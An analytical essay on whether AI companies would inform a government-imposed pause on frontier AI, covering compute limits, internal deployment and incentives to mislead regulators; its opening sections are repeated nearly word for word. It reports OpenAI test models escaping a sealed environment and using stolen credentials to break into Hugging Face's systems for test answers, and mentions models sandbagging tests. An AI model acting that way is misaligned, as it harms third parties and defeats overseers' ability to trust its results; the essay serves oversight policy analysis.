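# Can AI companies be relied on to inform a government-imposed pause?

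## What a government-imposed pause is, and why it would depend on the companies

A government-imposed pause on AI is an order by a public authority that temporarily stops or limits the development or release of frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest general capability that exists when the order comes. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, and nearly all of the work happens out of public view. Calls to slow or pause AI development grew louder in the summer of 2026, after models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems, but no government appears to have ordered a general pause by early November.

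If a government imposed a pause, the regulator (whichever public body imposes, checks or lifts the pause) would need facts about models, chips and research that the companies have and it lacks. This information asymmetry would matter more because the companies would have an enormous stake in what the regulator decided.

### Stopping training, stopping release, slowing down

The most thorough kind of pause is a halt on training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a version in which governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips, move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let someone reach the same capability with less compute. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants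 to intervene at the training stage because later stages are much harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Some proposals go further. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pause that would also cover investment, the manufacture of the most useful chips, and new algorithms. The pause would end once it was clear how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Much of the evidence for that judgement would have to come from the companies waiting to resume development.

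A halt on release is narrower, because the company may still finish training the model but may not offer it to the public. The United States did something like this to individual products in 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Outsiders can check compliance with a release halt fairly easily, since anyone can see whether a product is on sale, but they can't see internal deployment, which is the company's own use of the model. A company could fully obey the halt while using its best unreleased model to help build the next one.

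A government could also limit the pace of development, so that it continues but more slowly. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released in late July 2026, concerns this kind of limit. More than 1,200 people from the leading AI companies signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The statement says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause but don't want a pause itself.

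A pace limit may well require the most information of these measures, even though it sounds like the mildest. To enforce a halt on training, a regulator has to establish whether a certain kind of run is happening. A regulator holding a company to half its former speed must know both its former and present speeds, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Barnett makes the related point that steering or slowing development takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

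A company can also pause without an order, and OpenAI did so on a small scale. After the break-in, it said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved and restricted research access to it. In a voluntary pause, the people who decide when to stop and restart also have the facts, whereas under an order the regulator decides and the company has the facts. The safety pact that President Trump reached with leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do it.

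A company that halts voluntarily loses ground to competitors that continue. Experts told Nolan that this is why no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. So an AI company can have a selfish reason to want a pause, and even to want a well-informed regulator, as long as the regulator is equally well informed about the company's rivals.

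### The claim that companies will mislead by default

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people argue about AI risk, raises the doubt about whether companies would tell the regulator the truth. It began with the post *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, which describes a hypothetical company that its author could support in building frontier models. Among other things, the company's executives would constantly say, in interviews and testimony, that a pause will probably become necessary. A board with no money in the company would decide when to stop, and the company would have a reputation for honesty and for keeping commitments.

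One reader replied that this left out what the company would do once the pause had begun. It ought to show in advance that it would contribute to governing the pause, because a government that imposed one would not know very much, and "by default companies will aim to actively mislead them" in order to end the pause or gain a competitive advantage. The reply runs to one sentence on the point and cites no cases. Spelled out, with a step that the commenter leaves unsaid, the argument goes like this:

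1. A regulator running a pause would lack much of the information it needs, and the companies would have it. Whether this is true depends on what the regulator must know in order to start, run and end the pause, and on how much of that a public body can find out alone.
2. Each company would profit if the pause ended early, or if it came out ahead of its rivals. The evidence here is economic: what a month of delay costs, what a lead is worth, and what a company stands to lose if someone exposes it.
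3. A company that would profit from a regulator's false belief will, by default, try to create that belief. What AI companies told governments about their failures in 2026 bears on this, and so does the conduct of firms in older industries that supplied the data for their own regulation.
4. The regulator has no reliable way to catch the deception. (This is the unsaid step. A regulator who could check everything would have little reason to care about anyone's intentions.) Capability tests, chip monitoring, inspectors and whistleblowers are all attempts to make this premise false.

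Therefore the regulator cannot rely on what the companies report, unless a company has given good reason beforehand to expect its cooperation.

The claim about profit is the easiest to accept. In *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, Eli would have the company warn every new employee that its default plan is to pause one day and that their shares might collapse when it does. The commenters suggest the shares would fall because investors have already paid for advances that would no longer be coming. This matters for the reporting problem too, because the engineers who would compile a report for the regulator may have savings that depend on its contents.

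*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a record of an online conversation that its poster calls casual and not especially rigorous, also argues that a company could gain from cheating because a secret AI model can still do valuable work for its owner. A weapon of mass destruction, by contrast, is of little use unless others know about it. I wouldn't put any weight on the conversation's predictions (one is that a ban on training could last three or four years at most before someone defects), but this argument doesn't depend on them.

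## What a government-imposed pause is, and why it would depend on the companies

A government-imposed pause on AI is an order by a public authority that temporarily stops or limits the development or release of frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest general capability at the time of the order. A small number of companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Training one takes a very large number of specialised chips, and the companies do nearly all of this work out of public view. Calls to slow or stop AI development grew in the summer of 2026, after models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. As of early November 2026, no government appears to have ordered a general pause.

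If a government imposed a pause, the regulator (whichever public body imposes, checks or lifts it) would need facts about models, chips and research that the companies have and it lacks. This information asymmetry would matter more because the companies would have an enormous stake in what the regulator decided.

### Stopping training, stopping release, slowing down

The most thorough kind of pause is a halt on training. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a version in which governments ban training runs above a set amount of compute (the processing capacity of AI chips), move all large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let someone reach the same capability with less compute. Companies could keep running their existing models for customers. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to intervene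 at training because the later stages are much harder to control. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a few chips are enough to run it afterwards, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

Some proposals are broader. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a pause that would also cover investment, the manufacture of the most useful chips, and new algorithms. The pause would end once it was clear how to develop AI somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe. Much of the evidence for that judgement would have to come from the companies waiting to resume development.

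A halt on release is narrower, because the company may still train and finish the model but may not offer it to the public. The United States did something like this to individual products in 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Outsiders can check compliance fairly easily, since anyone can see whether a product is on sale. But they can't see internal deployment, the company's use of the model inside its own business. A company could comply fully with a release halt while using its best unreleased model to help build the next one.

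A government could also limit the pace of development, so that it continues but more slowly. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement released in late July 2026, is about this kind of limit. It was signed by more than 1,200 people from the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. It does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

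A pace limit may well require the most information of these measures, even though it seems the mildest. To enforce a halt on training, a regulator has to establish whether a certain kind of run is happening. To hold a company to half its former speed, the regulator must know both the former and present speeds, and there is no agreed way to measure either. Barnett makes the related point that steering or slowing development requires largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

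A company can also halt work without a government order. After the break-in, for example, OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased research model involved, which was a small halt of this kind. In a voluntary halt, the people who decide when to stop and restart also have the facts, whereas under an order the regulator makes those decisions and the company has the facts. The safety pact that President Trump sought from leading AI companies in September 2026 is voluntary. He asked them for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not explained how it will monitor whether they do it, as the Associated Press (2026) noted in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*.

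A company that halts voluntarily loses ground to those that don't. Experts told Nolan that for this reason no single company can credibly slow down alone, and that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. So an AI company can have a selfish reason to want a pause, and even to want a well-informed regulator, as long as the regulator knows as much about its rivals.

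### The claim that companies will mislead by default

A discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people argue about AI risk, includes a short statement of the doubt about whether companies would tell the regulator the truth. The post that began it, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, lists the conditions under which its author, whom a commenter calls Eli, could support a hypothetical company in building frontier models. The company's executives would say constantly, in interviews and testimony, that a pause will be imperative if nobody has learned to control such systems in time. The company would have a reputation for honesty and keeping commitments, and a board with no financial stake in it might decide when to stop.

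One reader replied that it also matters what the company does once the pause has begun. It ought to show that it would contribute to governing the pause, because a government that imposed one would be ignorant of a lot, and "by default companies will aim to actively mislead them" in order to end the pause or gain a competitive advantage. The commenter spends one sentence on the point and cites no cases. Spelled out, with a step that the sentence leaves implicit, the argument goes like this:

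1. A regulator running a pause would lack much of the information it needs, and the companies would have it. Whether this is true depends on what the regulator must know in order to start, run and end the pause, and on how much of that a public body can find out alone.
2. Each company would profit if the pause ended early, or if it came out ahead of its rivals. The evidence here is economic: what a month of delay costs, what a lead is worth, and what a company stands to lose if someone exposes it.
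3. A company that would profit from a regulator's false belief will, by default, try to create that belief. What AI companies told governments about their failures in 2026 bears on this, and so does the conduct of firms in older industries that supplied the data for their own regulation.
4. The regulator has no reliable way to catch the deception. (This is the implicit step. A regulator who could check everything would have little reason to care about anyone's intentions.) Capability tests, chip monitoring, inspectors and whistleblowers are all attempts to make this premise false.

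Therefore the regulator cannot rely on what the companies report, unless a company has given good reason beforehand to expect its cooperation.

The claim about profit is the easiest to accept. Eli would have the company warn every new employee that its default plan is to pause one day and that their shares might collapse when it does. A commenter replying to *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* explains that shares might collapse because investors have already paid for advances that would no longer be coming. This matters for reporting too, because the engineers who would compile the figures for the regulator may have savings that depend on what those figures show.

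*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a forum post built around an online conversation that its author calls casual and not especially rigorous, also argues that a cheating state gains more from a secret AI model than from a secret weapon of mass destruction. A state has to let others know about such a weapon to get any use out of it, whereas a model can do valuable work for its owner in secret. The forecasts in the conversation are guesses (one is that a ban on training could last three or four years at most before someone defects), but this argument doesn't depend on them.

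Commenters in the LessWrong thread disagree about how companies would behave by default. One argues that companies entering a pause would have more momentum towards rushing ahead than anyone else, because they would have a culture of scaling, pending deals that would make them rich, and a psychological attachment to building very powerful systems soon. Another replies that the thread is about a hypothetical company with a different culture, where many of the staff would have joined because of the danger. Both descriptions could fit different people at the same company, so what the regulator learns would depend a good deal on who writes to it. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, partly because the people who rise to lead them tend to believe in AI's benefits. He is probably right, but a company can lobby hard against an order and still report its training runs truthfully.

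The regulator would need some way of checking companies' reports even if the commenter is wrong about how most companies behave by default. If one of five companies under the order would report dishonestly and the regulator can't tell which, all five reports are doubtful, and the four honest companies have their own reasons to worry about the fifth.

### Four things that "mislead" can cover

People use the word for quite different failures, which call for different remedies. Take a company under a training halt with a compute ceiling.

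A company could make a false statement, for instance by telling the regulator that it has stopped a training run that is still going. This is the clearest case and the one best suited to penalties, if somebody can prove it.

A company could mislead by omission. For example, it could report every large training run accurately but never mention that its researchers have found a way to get the same capability from a tenth of the compute. The regulator would go on believing that its compute ceiling limits capability when it no longer does. Delaying a disclosure or answering a broad question narrowly can have the same effect. An omission is misleading if it leaves the regulator with a false belief about something the pause depends on. Eli's model company may still keep trade secrets and withhold information that would be dangerous to publish.

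Slanted framing is harder to identify, because the company has neither lied nor withheld anything. As a mild example, OpenAI wrote in its account of the break-in that "no models planned for upcoming release were involved". Someone who read only that sentence might think the public had no access to any of the models involved, but one of the two was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. OpenAI had itself disclosed Sol's part in the incident, so the sentence should not have misled anyone who read the rest. A busy official who reads only a summary could be misled more easily.

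Finally, a company may honestly report what it believes and be wrong. In the same incident, the two models got out of a sealed-off test environment, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If a regulator had asked OpenAI during those days whether its models had stayed inside the test environment, OpenAI could have sincerely given a false answer.

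If "misleading" implies intent, a company that doesn't know the truth isn't misleading the regulator, but the regulator ends up with the same false belief. The threat of a fine is less useful here because nobody chose to deceive. Ignorance may also be a large part of the problem. Barnett observes that nobody currently knows what capabilities a system will have before its developer trains it. Even after training, a model may underperform on a test of its own accord (a form of sandbagging) without its developer realising. Ignorance can also be hard to distinguish from omission, because a company that suspects an unwelcome answer can choose not to investigate.

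### What the US government can find out for itself

The main US body for testing AI models before release is a small division of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early in Trump's second term, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press, that is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, even though Britain has a much smaller frontier AI industry to monitor.

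It has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House forced out a former Anthropic researcher days after he took the post, which some officials attributed to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months. As of November 8, the head of the parent institute was filling in.

The public, meanwhile, has stopped seeing the results. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put a new executive order into effect. Testing continued internally, so the government still had the results, but outside researchers could no longer check them for mistakes or softened findings. In November the Associated Press reported, citing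 two former officials, that the center's staff had begun to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political pressure will shape the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Some officials also thought the executive order had given a new group the work the center was already doing, which leaves it unclear who would be the regulator in a pause.

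A government testing agency would still depend on the companies even if it had more money. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls, analysing the damage and sharing the data. An agency can buy a car, but the models that matter most in a pause are those that nobody outside the company can buy or use. Testers therefore need the company to tell them that a model exists and to give them access to it. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are harder to test. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate them, told the Associated Press that an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right final result, and that the mistake shows up only in the full record of its steps. When an agent works inside a company, the company has that record.

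The government has some sources of information that don't depend on the companies. Barnett mentions satellite images, analysis of power infrastructure and records from the chip supply chain, which can help show where large numbers of chips are. These sources are much less useful for finding out what the chips are computing.

OpenAI has talked with administration officials about preserving CAISI's power and has publicly called for it to have more resources and responsibilities. This is some evidence against the idea that companies want an ignorant regulator. But one would also expect it from a company that has worked with CAISI's testers since the Biden years and might otherwise face security officials with the power to delay its releases.

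## What the government would have to know to start, run and end a pause

A regulator has to decide when to impose a pause, whether companies are complying with it, and when to lift it. The table lists the main facts needed for each decision and how much the regulator could learn about them without the companies' help.

| Decision | What the regulator must know | Who has the information | What the regulator could learn alone |
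|---|---|---|---|
| Start | What the most capable models can do, including unreleased ones | The developer | The abilities of models already on sale |
| Start | How much of a company's AI research AI itself does | The company | Rough hints from spending and public statements |
| Comply | How many chips the company controls | The company, chip suppliers, cloud providers | A fair estimate |
| Comply | What those chips are computing | The company, and partly its cloud provider | Very little |
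| Comply | Which models the researchers use, and for what | The company | Almost nothing |
| Lift | Why a model was dangerous and whether the fix works | The developer, and any testers it has let in | Whatever published research shows |
| Lift | What the company learned during the pause | Its researchers | Nothing until it appears in a product |
| Lift | How close foreign rivals are | Foreign companies and governments | A good deal, from intelligence and from tests of released models |

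### Deciding when to start

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests one starting point in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), a set of proposals it wrote in about a week and calls tentative. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile from roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for reaching that milestone range from 2027 to 2030, and some members would start the limits now.

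A regulator would have trouble observing this milestone because it depends on what a company would choose in a situation that may never arise. The company's own managers might disagree about what it would choose. The group also worries that companies may pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agrees they have reached this one.

Tests may not settle the matter either. Anthropic concluded in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had scored too high on most of the company's tests of autonomous work for them to be informative. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic therefore relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. Even with full access to the model, a regulator couldn't have repeated the survey without those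 16 people, who may have been better placed to judge than anyone else.

How a company divides its compute might be a steadier indicator. If the share going to models that work inside the company grows faster than the share serving customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates this measure as moderately to highly feasible, because companies probably track their compute closely to control costs. Outsiders can estimate the division from spending, but their estimates lack detail.

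Under an executive order of June 2, 2026, AI developers may voluntarily give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). Agencies must also design a classified test of models' cyber abilities. But because the access comes shortly before a release, a company could already have used the model internally for months. A test of hacking skill also doesn't show whether a model can replace an engineer. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that in mid-October the framework was still unpublished and outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

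Officials can also ask the companies. On December 3 the administration's Super Intelligence task force met executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set AI safety deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). But the meeting followed from September's voluntary safety pact, which does not let officials require a company to describe its best internal model.

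In an older design, a failed test triggers the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar models. Other developers hear of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. The first developer then investigates the problem and adds safeguards, and work resumes only when the models reach a safety threshold. In the compulsory version, an outside auditor runs the tests and a regulator alerts the other developers.

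Alaga and Schuett do not specify what counts as failing or which models count as similar. Similarity might depend on a model's architecture, size, training data or compute. A rival company that claims its model is exempt because it is different can support that claim only with facts it normally keeps secret.

A company might also falsely report a danger to trigger a pause, either to hold back its rivals if it is leading or to catch up if it has fallen behind. So the regulator can't assume that an alarming report is true just because it seems to hurt the company that made it.

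### Checking compliance under four designs

Once a pause is in force, what the government needs to know depends on what the order limits. The AI Futures Project offers four designs, some of which require much more judgment from inspectors than others.

Under the simplest design, companies may use their compute only for external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, and must leave any spare chips idle. Inspectors have to confirm that the chips do nothing else, which takes little judgment because any training run breaks the rule, whatever its purpose. A company could still have an outside firm generate training data with its model and send the data back, so the group would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on records of customers' use. Even a company that complied fully could stockpile data for later training, and its engineers could keep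 finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group regards this design as a stopgap.

A looser design sets minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for external inference and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% may go to capability research, including training, experiments and the internal use of models for that work. The inspector has to check how the company labels its computing and decide what counts as a customer and what counts as safety. Auditors with an employee's access could compare the labels with the company's records. Measurements from outside are a poor substitute. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone constrain hidden computation only weakly. Existing law doesn't supply the figures on compute use either. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the regimes that apply above a threshold of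 training compute and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

The nine-month rule restricts models rather than compute. A company could use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. An inspector would therefore have to decide whether a newer model's work was helping with AI research. Writing code for a training run would clearly count, unlike fixing the billing system, but the answer is less clear if the model speeds up a database that both the researchers and the billing staff use. The group thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction. It would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, unless these prove too complicated or too easy to abuse. The date when a model "finished training" could also be disputed if its developer keeps updating it.

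This rule would also help the regulator because companies would probably release a model to the public before they could use it for research, giving outsiders months to test it first.

The most ambitious design caps risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Several outside assessors, each with the same access as an employee, would estimate the risk over a coming period, and the company would be under the cap if a weighted average of their estimates was. The assessors would have to know both what the company was doing and what it planned to do, for example if a training run produced a more capable model than expected. They would rely almost entirely on judgment, because they would be forecasting.

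The group prefers this design if a government can run it well, because it would let companies go faster once they had made their work safer. The group also expects companies to pressure the assessors to find their models harmless. An investigator can prove that a company misreported its chips, but would struggle to prove that an assessor's estimate was biased.

### What mislabelled chips can hide

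A company with 1,000,000 chips under the 70/25 floors must put at least 700,000 on external inference and 250,000 on published safety research, which leaves at most 50,000 for capability research. If it secretly moved 50,000 chips from external inference to capability research and kept reporting them as external inference, it would double its capability research by moving only 5% of its chips. An inspector whose measurement of external inference was accurate to within 10% couldn't tell the true figure of 650,000 from the reported 700,000.

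Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a regulator might divide a company's compute. In his main scenario, the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. On that assumption, a company using twice the permitted chips would do research about 41% faster. Over a year-long pause, it would gain the equivalent of nearly five months of research at the permitted pace.

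The gain is smaller if safety research also improves capability. The AI Futures Project assumes this effect is equivalent to another 5% of compute, so an honest company would already have the equivalent of 100,000 chips on capability research. The mislabelling would bring that to 150,000, a gain of nearly three months over the year. Both estimates are rough, but it seems clear that a small error in the regulator's totals can hide a useful lead.

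A company might not have to lie, because the categories are open to argument. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to accounts it made public in October when it filed to sell shares. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of that. Free access to its Claude models took at most another $640 million. Free users are probably external customers, but a regulator would have to say so, and the answer could change how up to 7% of the bill is classified, which is more than the whole 5% allowance for capability research. These are shares of spending, which need not match shares of chips. Even with free users included, Anthropic would have had to more than double the share going to outside users to reach 70%.

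The filing also indicates how much a regulator can learn from public documents. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers. The public version omits the total of its long-term computing commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The filing did reveal that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). A regulator running a pause would want to hear of such a delay when it happened, and couldn't wait for the company to file for a share sale.

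### Models that stay inside the company

Internal models are the hardest to observe, because outsiders can't buy access and test them. Users will also find many of a public model's faults, but an internal model may have no outside users, and its developer can change it from week to week.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what companies should report. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does work that shapes the company's own research or systems, such as generating training data, even if the public can use it too. This definition is sensible for a pause, because a released model can speed up research just as a secret one can.

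A company would answer questions about its models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. It would state how its internal models compare with its public ones and what share of its internal inference they take up. It would list the tasks they do and say whether they typically work for seconds or for days without human steering. It would report what proportion of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. It would send some of this to regulators in confidence and publish a summary, every 90 days or whenever its use of the models changed significantly.

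Charnock and colleagues accept that the full list has costs for companies, and they pick out four items as especially useful for little burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and how it would respond to them
- how the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models
- what safeguards are in place
- how much of the training process human experts review

The four do not include the share of compute, which an inspector would need to enforce the 70/25 floors, or the tasks that the models do, which the inspector would need to enforce the nine-month rule. A company might resist reporting either, partly because both are commercially sensitive, but a regulator that accepted only the four would lack much of what it needed.

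Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find the reports difficult to verify and that a developer could understate its risks. But they think developers "face only weak incentives to mislead" because California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. This creates a written record that others can use if a company's claims turn out to be false. The argument is fair for routine reports but weaker for a pause, when a false report could gain a company months of extra research. Nobody can use the written record against the company until they discover that the report was false.

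For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside assessors access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. This is good evidence that the information exists and that companies can share it with outsiders. However, until a company had approved the use of its private information, it could drop out without public notice. It could also have details removed. A regulator would need the same information from companies that would rather not take part.

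### Telling safety research from capability research

The 25% floor would also be hard to check, because a single project can be both safety research, which is supposed to make models less likely to cause harm, and capability research, which is supposed to make them able to do more. Alaga and Schuett give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety technique that also improves capability. In it, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. An inspector can't separate the two kinds of research by monitoring the chips. A cloud provider can see whether a customer is training a model or running one, as Gan notes, but can't tell from this what the training is for.

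The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture. It also expects a regulator to be bad at sorting it, partly because the company knows much more than the regulator and partly because the line is unclear enough that even an honest researcher might not know which side a project falls on.

Compulsory publication is meant to remove the need to sort safety research from capability research. The company would have to publish the results of everything it ran on its safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the benefit, so it would do better to use it for safety. The auditor can then check whether the company published the work, which is much easier than determining what the work was for.

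The exceptions to full publication bring back some need for judgment. If a company had to publish everything, it would keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments, and researchers might then learn little from them about the models the company actually uses. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability advance was published, which would require them to recognise one.

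The group would begin with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capability research, and raise the floor to perhaps 25% once the rules seemed to be working. This is a sensible way to test the incentive, but a trial might not reveal one of its limits. Publishing capability research removes a company's private advantage from it, but the research still happens and everyone can use it. A company that cared more about the field's progress than its own lead would lose little by publishing, and foreign developers outside the pause could use the results at once.

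The group also describes a version without publication, in which auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much any capability insights were worth to the company. This version would require the judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and compute for safety work during a pause and capping the capability gains it may produce. A regulator would still have to measure those gains in models that only the company has.

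### Deciding when to lift the pause

Alaga and Schuett propose that work resume once the models reach a safety threshold. They think this threshold should perhaps be higher than the one that triggers a pause, so that a model that failed one set of tests would have to pass a harder and more varied set. By then its developer should have contained the model, worked out why it failed, tried to make it safer, and put controls on its use. They don't say what score would be enough. They expect the decision to involve uncertainty and discretion, and to depend on social and organisational matters as well as technical ones. In the compulsory version of their scheme, the regulator makes the decision based on the auditor's recommendation.

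The developer would do most of the investigation, because it has the model and the staff who built it. An auditor could repeat the tests and run others, but the explanation of what went wrong would come largely from the company that wants to resume. The other companies may be even more impatient to resume, because they had to stop over someone else's model, and each would have reason to argue that its own was never dangerous.

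Passing the tests is only useful if the company releases the model that passed them. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one the company released. One remedy is to compare a hash of the tested model with a hash of the released one. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it would almost certainly change if anyone altered the file. This part of the decision to lift a pause needs hardly any judgment. But developers often update a model after release, and each update would need a new check.

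The regulator would also have to know what the companies had learned during the pause. A pause on large training runs doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods on small models. If companies apply a year of these improvements at once when the pause ends, capability could jump well past what the regulator expected when it agreed to lift the pause. Alaga and Schuett would prevent this by making the pause slow capability research too. Otherwise the regulator needs an account of every useful idea the companies have had since the pause began, and some of those ideas may not be written down.

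The decision could also depend on China's progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. The project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to take the lead. A company could cite this threat to argue for lifting the pause early. In this case, at least, the company has no special access to the facts, and the regulator can compare its claim with intelligence reports and with tests of the models that Chinese companies have released.

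## When misleading the regulator pays

A company tempted to mislead the regulator has to weigh what it would gain against the chance of getting caught and what it would then lose.

### What a company could gain

The most obvious gain from misleading the regulator is an earlier restart. During a halt on training, a company can keep selling its existing models but earns nothing from the next one. The delay also makes it harder to raise money. A company about to sell shares to the public would much rather have permission to resume before the sale.

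A company could also gain a lead by doing secret research during the pause, and that lead may be worth more than the earlier revenue. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize, where arriving sooner improves a lab's chance of winning. In the model, racing labs run a higher risk of catastrophe than labs under a common rule, and removing the competition for the prize closes more than 90% of that difference. Impatience for income explains much less of the rush. The exact share depends on the assumed size of the prize and speed of the race, so I wouldn't rely on the 90%. But if the labs mostly want to beat each other, a secret lead is very tempting, because it is easiest to build while every rival has stopped its research.

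Finally, a company could steer the regulator towards a pause that restricts its rivals more than itself. If it has found a way to train good models with little compute, a low compute ceiling mostly hurts its rivals, and the company can recommend one without mentioning its discovery. Similarly, under the nine-month rule for models used in research, a company whose best model is ten months old could keep using it, while a rival whose best model is two months old would have to wait seven months to use its own.

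### Overstating the danger

A company may also gain by making things sound worse than they are. Exaggerating the dangers of AI in general can lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A misleading tip about one competitor, for example that it has secretly resumed training, can occupy that competitor with inspections or persuade the regulator that the pause has failed.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were warning that their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) asked what they had to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought that the warnings were meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares, and that the biggest companies were using safety to wall off smaller ones. Sarah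 Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms such as the military use of AI. Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, noted that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency. They were promising to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. (Stosz now works for an organisation that tests these companies' models, so he has a stake in who does the testing.)

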